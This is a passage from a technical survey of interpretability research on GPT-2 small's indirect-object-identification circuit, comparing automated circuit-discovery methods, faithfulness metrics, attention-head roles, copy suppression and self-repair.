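*MIB* compares methods for finding causal variables on a larger scale. The whole benchmark covers four tasks and five models. Each method supplies a place in the model and a *featuriser*, a map that rewrites the activation there in new coordinates. The evaluators then change the coordinates that are supposed to hold a variable and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds directions by gradient descent, did best. SAE features did no better than neurons, which here means the activation's original coordinates with no featuriser.

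That is a poor result for SAEs, which are meant to separate what single neurons mix together. It agrees with Makelov and colleagues' finding that SAEs trained on web text gave no more control than frozen random directions. Over-splitting could contribute to both results. If an SAE splits one binary variable across ten features that are active on different prompts, transferring the variable requires finding the right features for each prompt, whereas DAS can put it on a single direction.

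However, the advantage of DAS is partly built in. DAS is trained on examples of how the output should change, which is what the benchmark scores, while an SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations. A high score also does not establish that the model itself uses the variable at that location, as the DAS direction in MLP 8 showed. The low score of SAE features is easier to interpret. Whatever the features represent, swapping them transferred the variables no better than swapping raw coordinates.

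*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later community competition on the benchmark, reports that featurisers with non-linear functions or small multilayer networks were substantially better at finding causal variables. One explanation is that models store some variables in curved or conditional ways that no single direction can capture. Another is that a more flexible featuriser has more ways to produce the desired output without matching anything the model does. For IOI, the random-weights test that Makelov and colleagues used on MLP 8 would help to distinguish these explanations. If a non-linear featuriser could also transfer the position signal through a layer with random weights, its high score would be due more to the featuriser than to GPT-2 small.

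## What do automated attribution methods find?

Dictionary features and searched directions divide a head's output into smaller parts. Researchers who automate circuit discovery usually leave the heads and MLPs whole and look for the connections between them that are needed for a task. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of these connections, or edges, if the input and the logits count as nodes and each head has three inputs (query, key and value). Wang and colleagues tested some of them by hand, while an automated method scores or tests all of them and keeps a small share.

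On IOI, automated attribution methods easily find the name movers, but the fastest methods can miss S-inhibition heads, which the original circuit depends on most. This happens partly because of the softmax and partly because these methods score each edge separately.

### Testing one edge after another

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed *ACDC* (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which automates the repeated patching that earlier researchers did by hand:

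1. Run the model on corrupted prompts, in which the task is absent, and store the activations.
2. Run it on the IOI prompts. Start at the logits, and take the edges that enter this node one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions have moved from the full model's, using the KL divergence. If it has risen by less than a threshold, leave the edge corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
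4. Do the same at the next node, working back to the input.

A removed edge stays corrupted in all later tests, so ACDC measures each edge in a model that has already lost others.

In one result on IOI, every head that ACDC kept belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and these heads formed a three-layer chain that sufficed for the task. However, ACDC tends to miss the negative name movers. This is expected if the experimenter measures damage by the logit difference. Corrupting an edge from a negative name mover raises the logit difference, which counts as no damage, so ACDC removes the edge. Under the KL divergence, any change in the predictions counts as damage, but ACDC still recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

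ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests, which is slow even in GPT-2 small.

### Estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with an estimate. Their *edge attribution patching* (EAP) takes two forward runs and one backward run for all the edges together. The forward runs give each node's output on the original prompt, $z_u$, and on the corrupted one, $z_u'$. The backward run gives the gradient of the logit difference *M* with respect to each node's input. The score of the edge from *u* to *v* is

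$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u'-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor series, and it predicts how much the logit difference would change if the edge carried its corrupted value, assuming the change is linear. If the output of *u* changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient at *v* is (0.2, 0.3), the predicted change is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. A node's input is the sum of everything that enters it, so all the edges into *v* share one gradient and one backward run is enough. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

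They judged the method by how well it picks out the edges of Wang and colleagues' circuit. On IOI, it did better than ACDC. Only six edges outside that circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

The estimates are rough. Patching every edge exactly would have taken too much computation in GPT-2 small, so Syed and colleagues checked the estimates in a smaller model that completes the documentation of Python functions. There they explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects, and the slope of the fitted line suggested they were about twice too large. The worst estimates were for edges from the token embeddings.

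Syed and colleagues also grouped the IOI edge scores by the class of head each edge comes from. Edges from name movers mostly have negative scores, since corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from negative name movers mostly have positive scores. Scores for edges from previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads are centred on zero. This may partly be because these heads have effects of opposite signs. For example, an S-inhibition head directs the attention of both name movers and negative name movers, and more attention to Mary makes the negative name movers lower Mary's logit further.

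### Why heads that steer attention score low

A name mover writes the name directly to the output, so corrupting its edge to the logits removes the name. An S-inhibition head affects the output only by changing where a later head attends, so its effect passes through that head's softmax.

If a name mover attends only to Mary and John, and Mary's attention score exceeds John's by *d*, then Mary's attention weight exceeds John's by $\tanh(d/2)$. For example, if four S-inhibition heads each add 1 to the score gap and nothing else contributes, *d* is 4, Mary gets 98% of the attention, and the weights differ by 0.964. Without the four heads the weights would be equal, so together the heads account for all of the 0.964.

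When the heads are scored separately, EAP gives each one a score of about 0.035, the slope of the nearly flat curve at *d* = 4. Exact patching also gives each head a low score, because removing one head reduces the gap to 3 and the difference in weights to 0.905, a loss of 0.059. With a threshold of 0.1, both methods discard all four heads. ACDC discards the first head it tests but keeps the other three, because removing a second would reduce the difference by another 0.14.

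Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the flat slope with *integrated gradients*. They run the model on blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, from mostly corrupted to fully original, and average the gradient over these runs:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z_u'-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\!\left(z'+\tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

Here *z* and *z′* are the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts, and five steps are usually enough. If the gap in the example grows evenly with the blend, the five slopes belong to gaps of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4:

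| Method | Size of each head's score | Heads kept at a threshold of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.035 | None |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.059 | None |
| ACDC | 0.059 for the first, 0.14 for the others | Three |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.19 | All four |

Hanna and colleagues present the last score as an estimate of exact patching. It is a poor estimate in this example, at more than three times the exact effect of removing one head. But it is close to 0.24, each head's equal share of the joint effect, and that share is more useful than the exact effect for finding heads that work together.

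In GPT-2 small, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the IO name. The softmax is steeper there than in the example, so the methods should differ less. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from integrated gradients were at least as faithful as those from plain EAP on six tasks, including IOI. Circuits from exact patching were sometimes more faithful than either.

The difficulty extends beyond heads that share a job. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan et al., 2026) shows that the effect of intervening on one pathway can depend on another that enters the same component. An attention score, for example, is the product of a query and a key. If the key at Mary's position contained nothing for the query to match, changing the query would not change the score.

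### Learning which edges to keep

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduces *edge pruning*, which gives each edge a mask between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the original activation and 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. Instead of scoring edges separately, the method uses gradient descent to adjust all the masks together, so that the predictions stay close to the full model's while a required share of the masks reaches 0. In the example above, lowering the masks of all four heads would shrink the gap and steepen the curve, and training would soon raise some of them again.

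Edge pruning takes a lot of compute. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 H100 GPUs to run it on a 13-billion-parameter model, and they suggested running a fast method such as EAP first. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) tried this on IOI in GPT-2 small in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*. They ran EAP with a threshold loose enough to keep many edges, then ran edge pruning on those edges, using the EAP scores as starting values for the masks.

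| Method | Logit difference of the circuit | KL divergence from the model | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | not given | 4 |
| Edge pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 |

All three circuits leave out about 94% of the edges, so each keeps roughly 2,000. The hybrid took 46% less time than edge pruning. Its circuit has a slightly lower logit difference and a slightly better KL divergence than edge pruning's, but differences this small, on one task, don't show which circuit is better. EAP was about 400 times as fast as the hybrid, and its circuit reached 92% of the hybrid's logit difference.

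Gu and colleagues found that, at high sparsity, EAP dropped some of the S-inhibition heads, whereas the hybrid kept 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. They call these heads cooperative because each has little effect alone. The softmax example shows how that can happen. In the hybrid, EAP removes only the edges with the lowest scores, and joint training selects among the rest.

The effect on the output is less clear. Wang and colleagues' circuit has a logit difference of only 0.24 without its S-inhibition heads. If the EAP circuit in the table is one of those that lost some of these heads, its logit difference of 3.13 means that the signal still reaches the output, through either the remaining S-inhibition heads or other routes among the 2,000 edges. Ablating the remaining S-inhibition heads in that circuit would distinguish between these possibilities.

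### The same edge at different words

These methods give an edge one score for the whole prompt. Head 5.5 may matter to head 8.6 only at S2, but the edge between them is either in the circuit at every word or not in it at all. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result. If an edge scores 100 at one word and −100 at another, the scores sum to zero and the method drops the edge. An edge with small effects at many words can also outrank one with a large effect at a single word.

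They measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges in two ways for each error. For cancellation, one ranking summed the absolute scores across positions, so that nothing could cancel, and the other summed the scores across positions before taking the absolute value. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their members, compared with 3.9% for lists made in the same way from different sets of prompts. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

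Haklay and colleagues' own method, PEAP, has a separate node for every component at every token, which raises the number of edges on ABBA prompts to about 593,000. It also adds edges from one token to another inside a head. To score the query, or one of the keys or values, PEAP recomputes the head's output, including the softmax, with that vector replaced, then multiplies the change by the gradient at the head's output. If the whole query of the name mover in the example lost its S-inhibition signal, PEAP would assign the query the full 0.964. The edge from a single S-inhibition head into that query still gets its score from the ordinary first-order formula, so part of the old problem remains.

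IOI prompts differ in length, so token 9 may be "John" in one and "store" in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into labelled spans (such as IO, "and", S1 and the words for the action) and add up the scores within each span. A language model can also make these divisions, and on IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits were nearly as faithful as those based on human divisions.

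One way to judge a circuit is to count how often its top prediction matches the model's, which is stricter than comparing average logit differences. By this measure, circuits that treat token positions separately did well at much smaller sizes than circuits that don't.

The method also treats ABBA and BABA prompts as separate datasets, because the IO name and S1 trade places between them. Kissane and colleagues found that head 8.6 has opposite effects on head 9.9's attention score for the second name in the two kinds of prompt. Pooling the prompts would average these effects, but with separate circuits an experimenter could test the finding by tracing how 9.9 reads the second name in each and comparing the results.

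### What a faithfulness score depends on

To test a circuit, an experimenter has to put something in place of everything outside it. Whatever the replacement still contains, the circuit doesn't have to supply:

| Researchers | Replacement for removed parts | What the circuit has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average over prompts with three unrelated names | Both names, and which one is repeated |
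| Hanna and colleagues | The same prompt with a third name in place of S2 | Which name is repeated |
| Haklay and colleagues | A prompt with three unrelated names | Both names, and which one is repeated |

In the second row, the prompts "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave" and "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave" are identical up to S2, so all activations before S2 are identical too. The previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, contribute to the circuit at the token after S1. Corrupting them there changes nothing, so that contribution adds exactly zero to their scores, whether the method is exact or approximate. A circuit without them can still be faithful by this test, because their replacement activations at that token are the same as the originals. In Wang and colleagues' test, however, removing the same two heads more than halved the circuit's logit difference.

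Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined such choices more widely in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation, and concluded that the task a circuit must perform depends on the ablation used to test it. A claim that a circuit is "87% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the replacement activations, the unit of ablation and the measure. A circuit can also pass Hanna and colleagues' test, which requires it to supply less, and fail the other two in the table without being wrong.

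*MIB* addresses this by fixing the evaluation conditions. In its circuit track, researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component. The evaluators measure faithfulness at each size on private test data and take the area under the curve, which avoids choosing an arbitrary threshold. In the first comparison, attribution methods and methods that learn masks did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well in the later competition.

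A common test makes methods comparable, but the ranking is still specific to the ablation the evaluators chose. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that even a circuit with perfectly faithful outputs can misrepresent what the full model computes. They cite the misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues described as a reason for concern.

### Scoring methods against the published circuit

Other evaluations use Wang and colleagues' circuit as the answer key. A method ranks all the edges, and the experimenter compares how many of the circuit's edges and how many others lie above each cut-off. The area under the resulting curve (AUC) is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues counted 1,041 edges as correct. They compared ACDC with *subnetwork probing*, which learns masks, and with *HISP*, which is close to attribution patching applied to nodes:

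| Measure of damage | Replacement | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Corrupted prompt | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Logit difference | Corrupted prompt | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| KL divergence | Zero | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Logit difference | Zero | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC ranks first in the top row and last in the second, although the two rows differ only in the measure of damage. With zeros as the replacement and the logit difference as the measure, it does worse than a random ranking. HISP's figures look far more stable, but they are almost identical for the two replacements on every task in the study, so the replacement may not have actually changed in those runs.

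A deeper problem is that the scores treat Wang and colleagues' circuit as the correct answer, although their own greedy search had shown that the model contains relevant parts the circuit lacks. A method that found those parts would score lower for it. Nobody can tell from the AUC whether the six high-scoring edges that Syed and colleagues found outside the circuit are errors of EAP or omissions of the original analysis. Conmy and colleagues warn that the published circuits probably include extraneous edges and miss more important ones, and Syed and colleagues express a similar reservation.

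Agreement between an automated method and the reference circuit is also weak evidence that either is correct. Wang and colleagues found their heads by patching and measuring the logit difference, and automated methods repeat or approximate that procedure, so a high AUC mainly shows that a fast version of the test matches a slow one. AUC also weights all 1,041 edges equally, so a method can miss the few that carry the S-inhibition signal and still score well. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits overlapped heavily with the reference circuits but were less faithful than those from integrated gradients, and concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness.

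Even so, researchers still use the original circuit as a reference. Gu and colleagues measured accuracy against it, reporting 0.698 for EAP, 0.759 for the hybrid and 0.772 for edge pruning, and they treat the recovery of all four S-inhibition heads as a success. The original circuit is a reasonable standard for those heads, since patching them reverses the model's answer, but less so for backup heads, which Wang and colleagues selected with a threshold they called arbitrary.

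Using a language model as the method adds a further complication, because the model may already know a circuit as famous as this one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built a system in which Claude Opus 4.1 designs experiments on one circuit component at a time and then explains its role. They compared its explanations with published ones for six circuits, including 18 heads of the IOI circuit. When they asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without any experiment, it listed the classes of heads with their layer and head numbers. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also showed signs of recall.

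The recitation was not perfect, as it also listed head 2.2, a previous token head, among the duplicate token heads and included head 1.4, which isn't in the circuit. During the experiments, the model did not state that it recognised the task, so someone who read only its explanations could easily have missed the problem, although one explanation of head 9.9 contained the phrase "name mover".

To test how much the system relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain its performance. Before the fall, the system might have been remembering the answer or detecting the true pattern despite the noise.

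They also ran a test that doesn't require a known correct grouping. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly affect the model's predictions. They swapped the query-key and value-output matrices of each pair of heads, used the change in predictions as a distance, and checked whether heads in the same class were closer to each other than to the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, and random classes of similar sizes scored about −0.28. This is modest support for the original grouping, but it is independent, because swapping weights played no part in finding the circuit.

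### Attribution from feature to feature

An edge between two heads says nothing about what passes along it. Kissane and colleagues therefore extended their direct feature attribution, which splits a feature's strength into contributions from earlier words, so that it could run backwards through several layers. Suppose that feature *j* of an earlier attention layer has strength $f_j$ at position *s*. Through head *k*, it contributes

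$$f_j\,A^{k}_{ts}\;w_{i,k}^{\top}\,W_V^{k}\,W_O\,d_j$$

to feature *i* at position *t*, before that feature's cut-off at zero. $W_O$ turns the earlier layer's direction $d_j$ into what the layer writes to the stream, $W_V^k$ turns this into part of a value vector, and $w_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature *i*'s encoder vector for head *k*. Repeating the calculation from each large contributor gives a tree of features that leads back towards the words of the prompt.

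With the attention weights $A^k_{ts}$ and the normalisation fixed at their values on this prompt, every term in the formula is a product of known numbers. The recursion runs only from one attention layer to another, because MLPs aren't linear and a contribution can't pass through them in the same way.

Ge and colleagues removed the second restriction with *transcoders*, networks that predict an MLP's output from its input through a few active features. With SAEs and transcoders, a path through the model becomes a chain of linear steps, so each node's effect can be computed without EAP's first-order approximation. They applied this at scale with a technique called Hierarchical Attribution, and analysed circuits for closing brackets, induction and IOI. Their IOI features related to "and" agree with those of Kissane and colleagues. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues note that the evaluation rests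 on only a few examples, so the agreement is better evidence of what the features are than of how much of the behaviour they explain.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Ge and colleagues call their graph linear "with respect to OV and MLP circuits", which means that it covers what heads write and what MLPs compute. It doesn't cover the query-key calculation that settles where heads attend. The recursion of Kissane and colleagues has the same limit. For many behaviours this may be a small loss, but the IOI circuit works largely by redirecting attention:

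| Link in the original circuit | Acts through | Appears with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads to induction heads | Keys | No |
| Duplicate token and induction heads to S-inhibition heads | Mainly values | Yes |
| S-inhibition heads to name movers | Queries | No |
| Name movers to the logits | Direct output | Yes |

A trace from the logit of "Mary" leads to a name mover head at END, then through the head's value vector to Mary's position and the word "Mary". The trace need not include John's second occurrence. If the model wrongly answered "John" on a prompt, the trace would have the same form, with John's position in place of Mary's. The trace therefore shows where the name came from but not why the head attended to that name instead of the other.

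A second trace could begin at a feature that an S-inhibition head writes at END. It would lead back through values to the features at S2 for a repeated name before or after "and", and then to the opening words. This trace contains the information that decides the answer, but it doesn't connect to the first trace. The link between them is the name mover's query, and changing the query has no effect when the name mover's attention weights are frozen.

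Feature circuits built on transcoders have the same gap in larger models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), who present the *circuit-tracer* library for finding these circuits, say that they often miss features relevant to attention. They cite Kamath and colleagues (2025), who try to close the gap by adding SAEs for attention outputs or the residual stream. With residual-stream features on both sides, one can split an attention score among pairs of features. Kissane and colleagues did this in their lookup table for heads 8.6 and 9.9, which supplies the link missing from the two traces for that one route.

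Attributing the attention score to its components doesn't show how much each component affects the attention itself. In the example with four S-inhibition heads, each head contributes a quarter of the gap between Mary's score and John's, but removing one lowers the difference in attention by only 6%, while removing all four lowers it by 100%. Even a correct and complete list of feature pairs and their shares of the score would not show how many pairs could be removed before the model answered John.

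## Do the heads do the same job on other text?

The labels for the heads in the IOI circuit all come from short sentences in which one person gives another something. GPT-2 small was trained on ordinary web text, where such sentences are rare. A "name mover" head might move names in all kinds of text, or it might do something broader that looks like moving names here because the prompts contain little else to move.

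### Ten features for every head

Kissane and colleagues used their dictionaries to inspect all 144 heads. For each head, they took the ten features with the largest share of their direction in that head's slice, and an annotator judged whether the ten belonged together. All ten did for 14 heads (9.7%). Another 8 heads had one or two exceptions, 4 had features of exactly two kinds, and the other 118 were more mixed. The estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two jobs comes from counting every head outside the first 14.

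Several heads from the IOI circuit appear in their list of notable heads:

| Head | Label on IOI prompts | What its top features respond to on web text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | Variants of "of" (the top six features) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | Repeated tokens (8 of 10 features) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | The previous token (all 10) |
| 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | Induction |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | Phrases of reasoning, such as "just because" and "in fact" |
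| 9.9 | Name mover | Copying, usually of names, with some induction |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | Physical or spatial properties, such as "back" and "full" |
| 10.6 | Backup name mover | Official titles |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | Completions that start with a capital letter |

The labels for simple operations, such as attending to the previous token, mostly hold up. The labels for the S-inhibition head and the backup heads don't appear at all. Their absence is weak evidence against those labels, because the SAEs for layers 7 to 11 reconstruct the IOI behaviour badly, and a feature that an SAE never learned can't appear in a top-ten list.

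The top ten features can give much stronger evidence against a head having a single role than for it. If two of them are unrelated, the head probably does at least two things, but even if all ten agree, there may be a second role further down the ranking. If a fifth of a head's features served a second role, ten features drawn at random would all come from the main role 11% of the time, or 35% of the time if the second role had only a tenth of the features. Taking the top ten instead of a random ten could hide a minor role even more reliably. The ranking also favours features that rely on one head, so it misses work that several heads share.

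Even the judgment that head 5.10 is mixed depends on how broadly the annotator defines a category. All ten of the head's features track the topic of the text and raise the logits of words that fit it. The annotator counted the head as mixed because some of the topics were unrelated, but Kissane and colleagues say "context head" would also be a fair description.

They therefore checked the conclusion for one head, 10.2, without an SAE. Its top features suggested that it copies a digit from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completes web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". They built a set of prompts for each role and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 hurt performance the most on both sets. Wang and colleagues had listed the same head as a backup name mover that attends equally to both names and copies both. The head therefore has at least three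 known uses, and IOI prompts could not have revealed the first two.

### Two kinds of induction

Kissane and colleagues' comparison of heads 5.1 and 5.5 shows that the label "induction head" can be correct but too coarse. On random tokens, 5.1 does induction mainly after a match of two or more tokens, while 5.5 needs only one.

They also tested this on real text, using passages in which a run such as A B C is followed later by A B, so that induction would predict C. They replaced the second A with a random token, which shortened the match from two tokens to one. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43. Head 5.1's direct contribution to the right token's logit also rises sharply once the match is longer than one token, while 5.5's stays about level. In a random sample of training text, 5.1 was mostly completing long matches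 when it attended strongly, and 5.5 was mostly completing short ones.

This leads to a prediction about an IOI prompt that nobody seems to have tried. In "When Mary and John went to the store and John gave a drink to", the token pair "and John" occurs twice. Head 5.1 should now attend from the second "John" to "went", and it may join the circuit even though the task and the answer are the same. Membership in the "induction heads" class would then depend on whether the template has "and" before the second "John".

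### The head that writes against the answer

Head 10.7 puzzled Wang and colleagues because it lowers the logit of the correct name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied the same head on web text and concluded that it has one main role there, which takes three steps:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
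2. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On an IOI prompt, the name movers predict "Mary", which already appears in the prompt, and head 10.7 lowers that token's logit. In this case, the suppression hurts the model's prediction because the copied token is the correct answer.

McDougall and colleagues tested the second and third steps using the head's weights. To see what the head writes, they computed its effect on every logit when it attends to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most. To see where the head attends, they built queries from the vectors the model uses to predict each token and compared them with the keys of all tokens. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the query for a token matched that token's own key best. The match was much less consistent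 when they built the queries from the representation of a token that has been read. This suggests that the head isn't simply matching similar vectors, even though GPT-2 small uses the same vectors for reading and predicting tokens.

They then asked how much of the head's behaviour this accounts for. They removed everything from its output except copy suppression. From each attended token they kept only the part of the output that lowers that same token's logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They compared the damage with that of removing the head's direct effect altogether:

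$$\text{effect explained}=1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

Each *D* is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, averaged over web text. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head reads kept 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it writes kept 81.1%, so most of the unexplained effect is in what the head writes. On the 1% of tokens where the head matters most, the figure rose to 88.1%.

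The 76.9% covers head 10.7's direct effect on the logits, which McDougall and colleagues found accounts for most of the head's effect on the model's loss. They don't explain when or how strongly the head suppresses a token, and they don't know why training produces such heads. Head 10.7 makes the model less overconfident, as Wang and colleagues had guessed, but this could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

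The new account is more informative than the label "negative name mover" because it specifies what triggers the head and covers tokens such as "Adobe" and "cocaine" as well as names. Across several models, heads that suppress copied names on IOI also tend to lower the logit that induction would raise on repeated random tokens, and head 10.7 scores highest on both in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues reached this account without learning a dictionary or searching for a direction. Their ablation divides the head's output by source token and by direction, but the directions are the model's own output vectors for words, and the unit they explain is the whole head. Kissane and colleagues later found features in layer 10 that suppress tokens from the context, and head 10.7 contributes most to them. This agrees with the earlier result but adds little to it.

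### Why backup heads step in

Copy suppression also partly explains why the logit difference hardly fell when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. With no prediction of Mary to suppress, head 10.7 stops lowering Mary's logit, which offsets part of the drop caused by the removal.

McDougall and colleagues measured this by comparing each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after they ablated the name movers. If head *c* contributes $x_c$ before and $y_c$ after, its share of the compensation is

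$$\frac{y_c-x_c}{\sum_i (y_i-x_i)}$$

The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, account for 39%.

Judging by the weights, the backup name movers attend less to a name when a name mover copies it, whereas the negative heads attend more. Backups raise the logit of whatever they attend to, so removing the name movers makes the backups attend more to Mary and copy her name. Makelov and colleagues found that name mover 10.0 responds to heads 9.6 and 9.9 the same way the backups respond to name movers.

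McDougall and colleagues tested whether the backups respond to the model already predicting Mary. They took the change that ablation causes in the backups' queries and removed the part along Mary's output vector. Most backups responded much as before, so these heads must be reacting to something else that the name movers write, which the paper doesn't identify.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same compensation on general text in several model families. They removed one head at a time and defined *self-repair* as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Many late heads showed some self-repair, but it was seldom complete. The amount varied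 widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Part of this has nothing to do with any other component taking over. The final normalisation step divides the stream by a factor *S* that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor drops to a smaller *S′* and every remaining logit grows:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

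Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The effect on IOI should be smaller because normalisation scales both names' logits together. The same 2% increase would add only 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56.

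They also found neurons in late MLPs that do what head 10.7 does. If an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Different neurons do this on different prompts. In one small model, no neuron was among the ten most important for this repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

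These mechanisms weaken Wang and colleagues' suggestion that the model learned backup heads because of dropout. McDougall and colleagues found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout, and the normalisation effect does not depend on training for redundancy.

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers also move names on general text, even when no other head has been removed. They did the same when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. So the two classes seem to respond to the same signal, which the earlier heads usually change before the backups read it. On this view, the backups are not spares, and their name reflects their place in the order of layers on one kind of prompt.

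Rushing and Nanda connect this to *iterative inference*, a broader and more speculative idea that each layer updates the current guess at the next token to make it more accurate. A later head can then do a job that an earlier one left undone. Some heads do write less when an experimenter adds the heads' output back into their input, as if it marked the job as finished, which supports the idea. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, and Rushing and Nanda also cite the S-inhibition heads as an example of complex circuitry that doesn't easily exist across layers.

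### Prompts that repeat both names

When Wang and colleagues repeated Mary as well as John, the model made many more errors, and its mean logit difference fell to 1.23. But it still got more than three quarters of the prompts right, even though ruling out every repeated name would have left it no name to choose. They ran this test only on the full model.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the circuit in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their DoubleIO prompts mention Mary again before John's second appearance, for instance by adding "Mary was happy" after "the store", and their TripleIO prompts add another sentence about her. The second column of figures below is for the original circuit with everything else mean-ablated, and the last is for versions to which they added edges.

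| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does far better on TripleIO than the model it is supposed to explain, with a logit difference about 2.6 times as large. This happens because of the way researchers test circuits. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the duplicate token and induction heads act only at the second John. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace the output of those heads at every other word, including the second Mary, with an average. This removes the signal that Mary appears twice, so the test setup effectively determines which name the circuit rules out.

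Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking" and trace it through the heads. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second John and the second Mary. In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to John as to Mary. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to John in both, which probably explains why the full model still tends to get the answer right.

They then repeated the original path patching on the new prompts. This found the same 26 heads and no others, but with extra connections. The heads that detect a repetition at the second John also detect one at the second Mary, where their effect has the opposite sign because it pushes attention away from the right answer. Including these connections added 10 edges to the original 110 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO, and lowered the circuit's logit difference to roughly 77% of the model's on both.

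The heads therefore keep their roles on these prompts, but it is wrong to summarize the circuit as crossing out every repeated name. The S-inhibition heads pass on information from whichever repeated names they attend to, and here some of them attend mainly to John. The reason is unclear, because John is both the subject of "gave" and the more recent of the two repeated names. A prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John, who liked Mary, gave a drink to" would separate these two explanations. If the heads follow recency, they should attend to the second "Mary", and the model should start to favor "John" as the next word.

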